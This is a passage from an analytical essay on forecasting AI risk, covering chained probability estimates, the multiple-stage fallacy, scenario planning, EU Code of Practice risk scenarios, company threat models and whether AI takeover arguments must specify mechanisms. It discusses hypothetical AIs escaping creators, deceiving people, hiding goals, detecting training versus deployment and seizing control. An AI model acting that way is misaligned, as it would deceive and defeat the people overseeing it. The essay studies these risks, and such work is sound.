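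The 16 per cent for running costs depends mostly on a guess about how much computation a human-level AI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that such an AI would cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023 if it needed as much as a human brain. Since nobody knew how much it would need, they gave equal weight to ten possibilities, from less than a ten-thousandth of that amount to more than ten thousand times as much. Nearly 15 of the 16 percentage points come from the two cheapest possibilities. Companies now sell AI agents that do hours of skilled programming for far less than $1 million an hour. Those agents can't do everything a person can, but they make the cheaper possibilities more believable. If only the two cheapest remained, and were equally likely, the factor would rise to about 73 per cent and the whole forecast from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent.

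For chips, the paper started from Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $4 billion a quarter and considered growth of 50 per cent a year, which it called "blistering". At that rate, revenue would now be about $17 billion a quarter, but Nvidia had already reported $51 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Revenue can rise through higher prices as well as more chips, and AI also needs power plants, but the paper's estimate of 46 per cent now seems too cautious. Robot production, however, is still far below the 40 million a year that the paper said the world might need.

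The last five steps concern things that could go wrong. None of them has stopped progress so far, but most of the period is still to come. If the risk of a war that derails AI is spread evenly up to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding one only from 70 per cent to about 75. The depression step shows why conditioning matters. A crash could follow if AI fails to deliver the profits investors expect, but that would mostly happen in futures where the earlier steps fail. It should therefore hardly lower a factor that assumes they succeed.

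Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that early AI was unlikely to speed up its own development much. They wrote that steam engines, electricity and computer-aided chip design had each helped to improve themselves, but that the effects took decades. If AI did speed up its own development, several steps would become more likely at once. There would also be less time for a war or a pandemic to intervene, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected success within ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

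The forecast could still come true, since its deadline is sixteen years away. But it was sensitive to errors all in the same direction. If a reader now put the first five steps at, for illustration, 90, 80, 73, 60 and 80 per cent and left the rest unchanged, the product would be 9.5 per cent, about 24 times the original figure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not estimate probabilities this way at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but Trump's chance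 on prediction markets was 75 per cent.

In the version of the argument quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky puts the failure to use conditional probabilities "first and foremost". Silver knew the rule, but it is hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change one's mind. In an invented example, a candidate has a 20 per cent chance of being strong and an 80 per cent chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of six stages, and a weak one has a 40 per cent chance. Before the race begins, the chance of passing any given stage is 51 per cent, and multiplying that figure across all six gives less than 2 per cent. The correct answer is 0.20 × 0.95⁶ + 0.80 × 0.40⁶, or 15 per cent. It is higher because a candidate who passes the early stages is probably strong. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 82 per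 cent.

Forecasters can also list a stage that events may skip. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but there was no fight because Trump already had enough delegates. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic who keeps adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. According to Arbital, the fallacy may be especially tempting to readers who know about overconfidence or the conjunction fallacy, since they hesitate to give anything a probability of 95 per cent.

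Nate Soares of MIRI made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between them, and Soares suspected that it depended heavily on the number of steps.

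Carlsmith had anticipated this worry and included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Soares put the three premises at 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the technology arrives, 2.7 on whether safe versions are much harder to build, and almost 5 on whether unsafe versions then cause a catastrophe. Most of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent therefore comes from disagreements about AI and society that would remain however many steps they used.

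Soares also gave quick estimates for the six-premise version, which came to 69 per cent. That was 8 points lower than his answer when he divided the same argument less finely, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake too, and ask whether their own framework is a trick. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, and that their probabilities really are conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's, but would also face a higher risk of war. As they point out, their 41 per cent for 2100 shows that ten steps can produce a high number, but it doesn't show that they adjusted the 2043 figures enough. They suggest a useful fix for readers who think some of the steps would succeed or fail together,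 which is to keep the least likely step in the group and set the others to 100 per cent.

### What a single estimate can hide

Carlsmith accepts that long chains invite bias, but he points out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Someone who guesses the probability of catastrophe directly, or uses only two premises, may overlook how many things have to happen. He told Soares that some arguments are conjunctive, and nobody should protect such an argument by declining to split it up. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

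Carlsmith thinks the skill is in dividing an argument "at the joints". If one underlying factor would make several steps likely, that factor should be a premise. In Silver's case, the factor might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster could put a probability on that, estimate Trump's chances of winning if it was true, and add the smaller chance that he would win even if it was false. The invented election calculation above has this form.

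Splitting an argument into steps also lets people examine one step without agreeing on the overall odds. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the argument for catastrophe to look for weaknesses in it. The argument starts with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed", which a reader can dispute without having a view on how governments would respond. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use, and researchers can test existing systems for that.

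Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step forecast has the same merit. Because it shows the steps behind its figure of 0.4 per cent, readers can see how heavily that figure depends on an even spread of guesses about the brain, and can compare the chip projections with Nvidia's accounts.

### Sotala's many routes to catastrophe

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala starts from the worry that people treat one story as the whole risk from AI. In the usual version, a research group builds an AI as capable as a human in every area, and the AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world.

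Sotala therefore varies the parts of the story separately: how large an advantage an AI might gain, when it might turn against humanity, how it might become dangerously capable, how it might come to act on its own, and how many AIs might be involved. The AI need not be superintelligent, since a narrower system might have a crucial ability that is enough to cause a catastrophe.

This is more useful than a list of complete stories because it separates requirements from the ways of meeting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has three requirements, and that each can be met in three independent ways, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. A single story picks one way for each requirement, so its probability is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But each requirement has about a 66 per cent chance of being met in at least one way, so the chance of a takeover is about 28 per cent. Judging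 the risk by the best-known story alone would therefore underestimate it about tenfold.

The same numbers can also produce an overestimate. Three ways to meet each of three requirements make 27 different stories. Adding up their probabilities gives 73 per cent, and treating them as independent gives 52 per cent. Both figures are far too high because the stories overlap. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and explicitly states that they can occur together. An AI that gathers power gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful, so counting those as two separate chances of disaster would count some futures twice.

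Giving every item a middling probability can make an outcome look too likely when the items are alternative pathways, just as it can make one look too unlikely when they are steps in a chain. Someone who never goes below 5 per cent will put the chance of at least one pathway happening at 40 per cent or more with ten supposedly independent pathways, and at 64 per cent or more with twenty. Readers may not notice the inflation, because breaking an outcome into examples tends to make it seem likelier. An optimist can make the same mistake by listing diseases that AI might cure and treating the cures as independent, when all of them depend on shorter human trials.

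### When it helps to ask for steps

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, splitting a step cannot change the product. Suppose that a regulator who receives good evidence for the blood marker has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. A critic could split acceptance into four stages: officials read the application, call a panel, win its support and sign the decision. At 80 per cent each, the chance of acceptance falls to 41 per cent without any new evidence about regulators. If the critic can show that panels often reject such markers, the original 80 per cent was too high. Otherwise, the four stages should each have had a probability of about 95 per cent.

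It is reasonable to ask for another step if the answer would bring in evidence or show where two people disagree, and if the step is necessary for the conclusion in dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included cheap robots because they were forecasting AI that does most human work. They say cost would not matter to a superintelligent AI that needed to design a deadly weapon only once. Their 0.4 per cent estimate is therefore relevant to claims that AI will provide abundant cheap labour, but it does not set an upper limit on the risk of a takeover.

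It also helps to split the opposite outcome into steps. Carlsmith rewrote his argument as a case for survival and got about 95 per cent, but in that version humanity survives if any one premise fails. Soares objected that this only restates the original calculation. He offered a case in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is easy and the research culture is competent. Multiplying illustrative chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, just as critics of long arguments for catastrophe object that it might happen without every step. A forecaster who accepted both Carlsmith's 5 per cent for catastrophe and the 22.5 per cent for survival would have more than 70 per cent unaccounted for, and would have to find the routes that the two lists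 had missed.

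## What do scenario planners and regulators require of a scenario?

Professional scenario planners seldom multiply probabilities, and many refuse to give any. They ask whether a scenario is plausible and internally consistent. European regulators now expect the companies that make the most advanced AI to write scenarios too, but with an estimate of how probable the harm is.

### From nuclear war to the oil price

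Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s to think about how a nuclear war might begin, which nobody could study from past cases. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Wiener in 1967, describes scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points". Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The demand to "say how" therefore dates from the start of the method, and it had a practical purpose because the steps show where someone could intervene.

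Pierre Wack made scenarios famous in business through his work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. His first scenarios mostly combined high and low values of obvious uncertainties, and managers found nothing in them to act on. His team then looked at what the oil-exporting countries wanted. Some of these countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production as demand grew. The team warned managers of a sharp price rise before the 1973 crisis, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

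Wack later compared this reasoning to predicting a flood on the Ganges. After heavy rain in the mountains, an observer can say roughly when the water will reach the cities downstream. A scenario with a mechanism this reliable is close to a prediction. But the oil story is a single success, reported by Wack himself, so it is weak evidence that the method usually works.

### The eight stages of intuitive logics

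This work led to a method called intuitive logics, which is now standard in many fields. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. The table applies them to an invented exercise on drug approval.

| Stage | What the planners do | Drug example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a focal issue | How long will new medicines take to reach patients in 2040? |
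| 2 | List the driving forces that affect it | AI research on blood markers, the regulator's budget, pressure from patients' groups, insurers' finances |
| 3 | Group the forces into clusters and draw arrows from causes to effects, ending in one outcome per cluster | AI research → evidence for the marker → regulator's decision → length of trials |
| 4 | Pick the two most extreme outcomes of each cluster that are still plausible | Trials take two years, or eight |
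| 5 | Rank the clusters by uncertainty and impact, and keep the top two | Length of trials, and time until insurers agree to pay |
| 6 | Cross the two clusters to make a grid of four futures | Short trials with slow payment, and three others |
| 7 | Add descriptions to each future | Which firms prosper and which patients wait |
| 8 | Write a story of how each future comes about | A firm in Basel asks the regulator to accept a marker, and so on |

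The planners draw the causal links at stage 3 and add the narrative only at stage 8. The stage 3 diagram is neutral, meaning that its arrows show what influences the length of trials but not whether trials get longer or shorter. The arrows also need not name the activities that connect one box to the next, so the diagram can be a mechanism sketch with many gaps that the writer of the narrative has to fill.

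By then the planners have chosen the ending. A writer who must reach "short trials with slow payment" will probably find some way to get there. MIRI similarly warns that people can almost always construct a story in which things go well. The diagram offers some protection if the writer uses only the causes it shows. This would rule out, for example, a story in which trials shrink because a new health minister orders it, since nobody had drawn that cause.

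### Why planners prefer plausibility

At stage 4 the planners ask for plausible outcomes rather than outcomes with, say, a 5 per cent chance. They think probability ties people too closely to past events and present knowledge, and the future may be more extreme than people would expect from either. A full set of probabilities also requires a list of everything that could happen, which nobody has for 2040. And managers who hear that one future has a 60 per cent chance may plan for that one and forget the others.

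Planners also require a scenario to be internally consistent. They will reject a story in which insurers refuse to pay for new drugs while drug firms' revenues double, unless they can find an explanation. But consistency is a weak test of likelihood, since a long chain of compatible steps can still be very improbable.

The best-known dispute about leaving out probabilities concerns climate scenarios. In 2000 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published forty scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, grouped under four storylines about population, trade and technology. The team, led by Nebojša Nakićenović, deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities. The panel's next report used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

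The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not tell how seriously to take a figure like 5.8 °C without some idea of its likelihood, and that if the experts gave no probabilities, less expert readers would make up their own. Those probabilities could differ from reader to reader. If one of four storylines accounted for 16 of the 40 scenarios, a reader who treated all storylines as equally likely would give it a probability of 25 per cent, while a reader who treated all scenarios as equally likely would give it 40 per cent.

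Arnulf Grübler and Nakićenović replied that scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements in nature, but not for emissions, which depend on social and political choices. They said any figures would be subjective opinions that people might mistake for scientific results. This fear is reasonable, because a reader who sees Carlsmith's "5 per cent" estimate of AI risk quoted elsewhere may not learn that he called his estimates unstable.

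Schneider's case is stronger when someone must decide how much to spend. A government that builds sea defences for 3 °C of warming rather than 5.8 °C has made a judgement about likelihood, even if it states no probability. The planners also make such a judgement when they leave some futures out. Grübler and Nakićenović's objection supports giving rough probability ranges and explaining them more than it supports giving no probabilities.

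Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) argued in *Climatic Change* that the more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder it becomes to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. They believed that detailed scenarios therefore make people underestimate the range of possible futures. Schoemaker's experiments had suggested the opposite, that scenarios offset overconfidence. Morgan and Keith showed that past energy projections had been overconfident, but their evidence for the effect of storylines came mostly from general research into judgement, such as work on the conjunction fallacy. They recommended making projections for a particular decision, with explicit probabilities.

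### An experiment on "plausible" and "probable"

If people understand "plausible" as roughly "probable", asking for plausible outcomes will not stretch their thinking as planners hope. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 university graduates recruited online. The participants saw stage 3 diagrams about deaths from Covid-19 in England and about British house prices, along with recent figures of 2,989 deaths in a month and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year later.

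The experiment had a 3×2 design. One third of the participants gave "probable" values, one third "plausible" ones and one third "surprising" ones. The diagrams were either simple or complex, and the complex ones had more forces and causal links. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Wording | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram |
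|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |

For house prices, "surprising" roughly doubled the range. The result for deaths is less reliable. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible". With the simple diagram, the answers varied so much that a few very large guesses probably account for the high average.

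"Plausible" and "probable" gave similar ranges, except that the "plausible" range for house prices was somewhat wider. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least that large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That is a one-sided test. An ordinary two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, would give about 8 per cent, so the exception may not be real.

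The extra causal links made no significant difference in either subject, although participants rated the diagrams with them as more complex. The researchers had expected more intermediate causes to mean more uncertainty and therefore wider ranges. They suggest that this effect might have cancelled out an opposite one, in which people who can't follow a complicated diagram fall back on past experience. The finding is compatible with the Istanbul experiment, in which a story about Poland raised forecasters' estimates, because nobody in the newer experiment judged how likely a story was.

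A questionnaire at the end showed that people don't treat "plausible" and "probable" as exact synonyms. Those in the "plausible" group linked the word with a compelling story, coherent causes and the absence of obstacles, but not much with strong evidence. So "plausible" may suggest a good story to people even when they give it much the same numbers as "probable".

The participants worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real exercise can take a group of experts several days. The experiment also measured the width of the ranges but did not measure their accuracy, so asking for surprises may produce useful extremes or merely wild ones. Still, the experiment gives planners reason to doubt that the word "plausible" alone will stop people from thinking about likelihood.

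### How governments and think tanks write AI scenarios

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains five stories about AI in 2030. They combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can develop and use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it replaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI changes the economy little. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems.

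The office chose its first set of scenarios, in 2023, by a more elaborate method than the four-way grid. It had five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose five for being diverse and informative rather than likely.

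The new edition still does not assess how likely the scenarios are, and the office tells readers that they are not predictions. Yet in its key findings, the office expects a few companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI. In one of the five scenarios, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build it. The office therefore seems to think Open Frontier is less likely than some of the others, and a department with a limited budget might reasonably want to know how much less likely.

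How much causal detail such a scenario needs depends on how officials use it. AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, the causes are shortages of computing power and good data and the limits of current AI designs. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts hardware supplies. An official checking whether a training scheme would cope with modest AI in 2030 doesn't need to know why progress slowed. The cause does matter to an official who wants to know whether progress might suddenly resume in the 2030s, because a new design could end the slowdown in Slow Burn, while peace could end the one in Open Frontier.

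The office also acknowledges some gaps. It assumes that more capable AI will lead to wider adoption, but warns that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could prevent this. It leaves out any new action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. This omission matters to anyone who reads Take-Off as a forecast, because a real government would probably respond.

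The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, filtered its AI scenarios in a similar way. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each factor could be true or false, which makes 512 combinations. It then ruled out pairs and triplets of values that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Excluding one pair removes 128 combinations, so each exclusion needs a good reason.

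The centre excluded, for example, an AI arms race between America and China without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as urgent enough. That causal claim is open to dispute, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, which did nothing to speed up research. The centre also left out futures in which people can freely download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said such futures are not unlikely, only less relevant to policy, so the number of its scenarios that involve misuse does not indicate how likely misuse is.

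With more factors, researchers cannot check the combinations by hand. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a study by Kyle Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and over 15 million combinations. Kilian's team used experts' forecasts to work out which values go together, so their consistency test depended on judgements of likelihood. They used a computer method to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the forecasts behind them.

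### RAND's test: consequential and demanding

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI forecasting for RAND. Large language models wrote most of the text, while the researchers gave directions, checked facts and revised. The researchers report that the drafts sometimes contained references to nonexistent papers, and that they checked every citation against the original.

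They recommend that governments plan for AI scenarios that are plausible, would be consequential and require preparation. Military planners already do this for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The second and third tests partly substitute for probability estimates, because they identify the futures where preparation would matter most. But if twenty scenarios pass all three tests and a government can prepare for only five, it still has to consider which are more likely.

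The reviewers also explain why officials often ignore forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. That requires some knowledge of the causes at work, which Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to provide.

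A plan should also include triggers, meaning observable events that prompt officials to reconsider it. RAND's examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are more definite than "when AI becomes very powerful", but officials could still disagree about whether they have happened. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI, in which the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. RAND doesn't specify whether succeeding half the time would be enough to meet its trigger for software projects.

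Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a threshold means once AI crosses it. A scenario can reduce that disagreement by stating in advance which of its steps an indicator bears on. The ability to complete software projects that last several weeks would matter much more to a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research than to one about shorter drug trials.

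### The scenarios that European rules call for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly meaning large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these mandatory duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

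The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This covers a takeover, but also less severe failures. Companies that follow the Code must therefore write down at least one way control might fail.

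The Code covers companies' scenarios in one sentence, which states that they "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each risk. The glossary defines these as scenarios in which a systemic risk from a model "might materialise". It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which here is assessing or reducing the risk. A company could therefore write one page or fifty, but would have to argue that its choice served that purpose.

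Later steps are more specific. Companies must use the scenarios for risk modelling, which the glossary defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to the harm. Their methods must be at least state of the art, but the Code doesn't name any. They must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though they can give the probability as "unlikely". Unlike the planners, the Code requires both a causal account and a judgement of likelihood.

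Detail also matters for two other rules. When companies test a model, they must match the skills of the people who might misuse it in the scenario, which they can't do if the scenario doesn't describe those people. A company may also skip some checks on a new model that is similar to an older, safe one if it foresees no "materially different" scenario for the new model. If the original scenario says only that "criminals use the model in a cyber-attack", almost any new model will fit it. If it describes a small gang that can't find weaknesses in bank software without help, a model that is much better at finding them clearly requires a new scenario. A vague scenario could make it easier to avoid further checks, so the Commission's AI Office has good reason to ask for more detail.

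The drafters ask for much more after a serious incident. A company must then report "the chain of events" that led to it, usually within two to fifteen days depending on the harm, and follow up with a root cause analysis. The drafters can ask for this how-actually account because investigators have logs to examine and people to interview.

The Code doesn't specify how likely a scenario must be to deserve attention, or whether a pathway should run to the final harm or may stop at a dangerous ability. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the results, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law, so the AI Office could still find a company's scenarios inadequate.

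### Threat models in company frameworks

AI companies usually use the term "threat model" for an account of how harm could occur, and their safety frameworks can be more exact than the Code. When Anthropic wanted to show that a model had not reached a danger threshold, its October 2024 policy required staff to make a convincing case that they had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. Each threat model had to cover the actors, the route of attack, the abilities the model would need to supply and the type of harm. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would track a type of risk only if someone could identify a "causal pathway" to severe harm.

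These requirements nearly amount to a demand for mechanistic detail, but they set different standards. OpenAI's condition requires showing how an outcome could happen, so one coherent route is enough. Anthropic's policy required the most likely routes and an argument that no unexamined threat model carried substantial risk. That argument is the hardest part to provide. Suppose a company studies three separate routes, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to disaster in a year, and routes nobody has thought of add another 0.4 per cent. Perfect protection against the three would still leave 40 per cent of the original risk.

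In practice, the frameworks test only one or two steps of a long pathway. Sarma and colleagues observe that the frameworks trigger extra precautions when a model shows a dangerous capability, not when people start to use it widely. This makes sense if attackers need the capability and can't get the same help elsewhere. Otherwise, a reassuring test result would be weak evidence that the overall danger is low.

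Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for finding such steps. In the fishbone method, an analyst starts from the harm and repeatedly asks "how might that occur?" In bow tie analysis, the analyst draws the causes of an undesired event on one side and its consequences on the other, then marks the safeguards that could stop each of them. Bow tie analysis also suggests when to stop adding detail. Once a pathway is specific enough to show where a safeguard would go and how it might fail, more detail is useful only if it would change the choice of safeguard. Koessler and Schuett warn that these methods are not enough for catastrophic risks from AI, and say that companies should also test what their models can do.

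### Is there a similar duty for claims of benefit?

The Code does not require a benefit scenario. A company that expects its model to cure diseases doesn't have to describe how, estimate the probability or report afterwards on what went wrong. The Code treats harms differently because it exists to protect people from harm that they did not agree to risk. It also has no step at which a company may offset a risk with expected benefits, so companies don't need to claim benefits to comply. But a politician who opposes a safety rule because it would delay cures is relying on a benefit scenario that nobody is required to write down.

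Voluntary scenario work is more balanced. The Government Office for Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth to the new edition, partly to give a fairer picture of the opportunities. In it, AI brings scientific breakthroughs, better public services and an economic boom, while people stay involved in most tasks. Convergence Analysis asks for threat models, which describe pathways to catastrophe, to be matched by "theories of victory", which describe pathways to avoiding it. It wants these theories to be plausible, to guide action and to keep working over time. A plan that held the risk at 1 per cent a year would still leave about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. The group says theories of victory have received far less work than threat models. Even a complete theory of victory would explain how humanity survives but not how people become richer or healthier.

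Other laws require evidence for some promises about particular products. A drug firm must show that a medicine works before it can sell it, and American advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. But American securities law gives companies considerable protection for forward-looking statements if they add suitable warnings. So a firm that sells a blood marker as a way to shorten trials will have to produce data, while an AI company that predicts the end of most diseases within ten years usually doesn't have to show any regulator how this would happen.

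## Must an argument for AI takeover say how it would happen?

Dubber and Lazar trace the usual argument for AI takeover to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a superintelligent AI would pursue its own goals whether or not they suited people, and would outsmart anyone who tried to contain it. They call such accounts a priori, meaning based on general principles rather than evidence. They add that even a broad catalogue of AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offers only one high-level conjecture about how people might genuinely lose control, namely that a superintelligence would deceive them.

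Dubber and Lazar also worry that a government given only an abstract argument may conclude that it can wait for clearer signs of danger, unless AI advances so abruptly that no signs appear. Contributors to online forums complain more bluntly. They want to know which routes to catastrophe would be easiest, so that people can block those first, but they often hear that the details don't matter because humanity would lose anyway.

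In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but they reject treating it like a separate species. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability and power. An AI that could run an electricity grid well has a capability, but it has power over the grid only if someone connects it or if it gets past the people who refuse to connect it.

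In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish describes a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two views of how AI capability leads to power. On the superintelligence view, AI more or less automatically becomes more powerful as it becomes more capable, so safety work concentrates on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent a capable system from becoming powerful. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems can wield power only if people and institutions make certain choices.

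Part of this disagreement is about a definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An AI that is superintelligent in this sense has power almost by definition. But "superintelligence" is a filler term, much like "outsmart", unless an author who relies on this definition also shows that someone could build such an AI and that it would get its way despite physical security and slow manufacturing.

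### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known reply is that people can often predict who will win without predicting how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky can only guess Kasparov's move in a given position by looking for the best move himself, and he would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". He can still believe that Kasparov is the better player, and that belief has content because it predicts the result.

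Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they also discuss mechanisms. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter, called "We'd Lose", covers how AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology.

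Chess players have made predictions of this kind exact. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains no moves, but it does depend on the ratings, which come from the players' earlier games. Humanity has played no earlier games against a superintelligent AI.

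The rules of chess also settle several matters that someone arguing for a takeover has to establish. The table shows what would have to replace those rules.

| In chess | In an argument for takeover |
|---|---|
| The players have agreed to a contest. | Some AI systems pursue aims that conflict with people's, or people hand over control without meaning to. |
| Past results show who is stronger. | Other evidence shows that AI would be better than governments and companies at gaining and keeping power. |
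| Both sides start with the same pieces. | AI's abilities make up for whatever money, factories and legal authority it lacks at the start. |
| A move takes effect at once. | AI can get through experiments, construction and transport quickly enough, or can afford to wait. |
| A losing player can't add pieces or stop the game. | People can't or won't shut the AI down, change the law or use other AI systems against it. |

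In chess, the starting position can matter more than skill. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, including 9 for the queen. A program that starts without its queen has 30 points, so its opponent has 30 per cent more material. If the two sides trade all their bishops and knights, the totals drop to 18 and 27, and the opponent's advantage grows to 50 per cent. At least one amateur has beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in roughly this way. People who doubt a takeover think humanity would start with a far bigger advantage, because it controls the power stations, chip factories and armies. The chess analogy can't show how large an advantage intelligence could overcome.

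Intelligence also does not remove every delay. The F-35 fighter aircraft took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI might design a weapon much faster than people could, but it would still need materials, a factory and test results, and it would have to get them without anyone stopping it. A defender of the takeover argument can answer that an AI might use existing technology or might be patient, but those are further claims that need their own support.

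Defenders have a better reply to the idea that people would simply notice and intervene, which is that people would have to succeed every time. If people had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempted takeover, and AI systems made 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Stopping almost every attempt may therefore not be enough. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. After a serious early attempt, people might strengthen their defences or stop using the systems responsible, so the chance of a takeover depends heavily on how fast people learn.

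So an author can reasonably predict a takeover without describing how it would happen. But the author can't justify confidence in that prediction by comparing it to chess, where players have a long record of results and nobody disputes the rules.

### Why defenders leave details out

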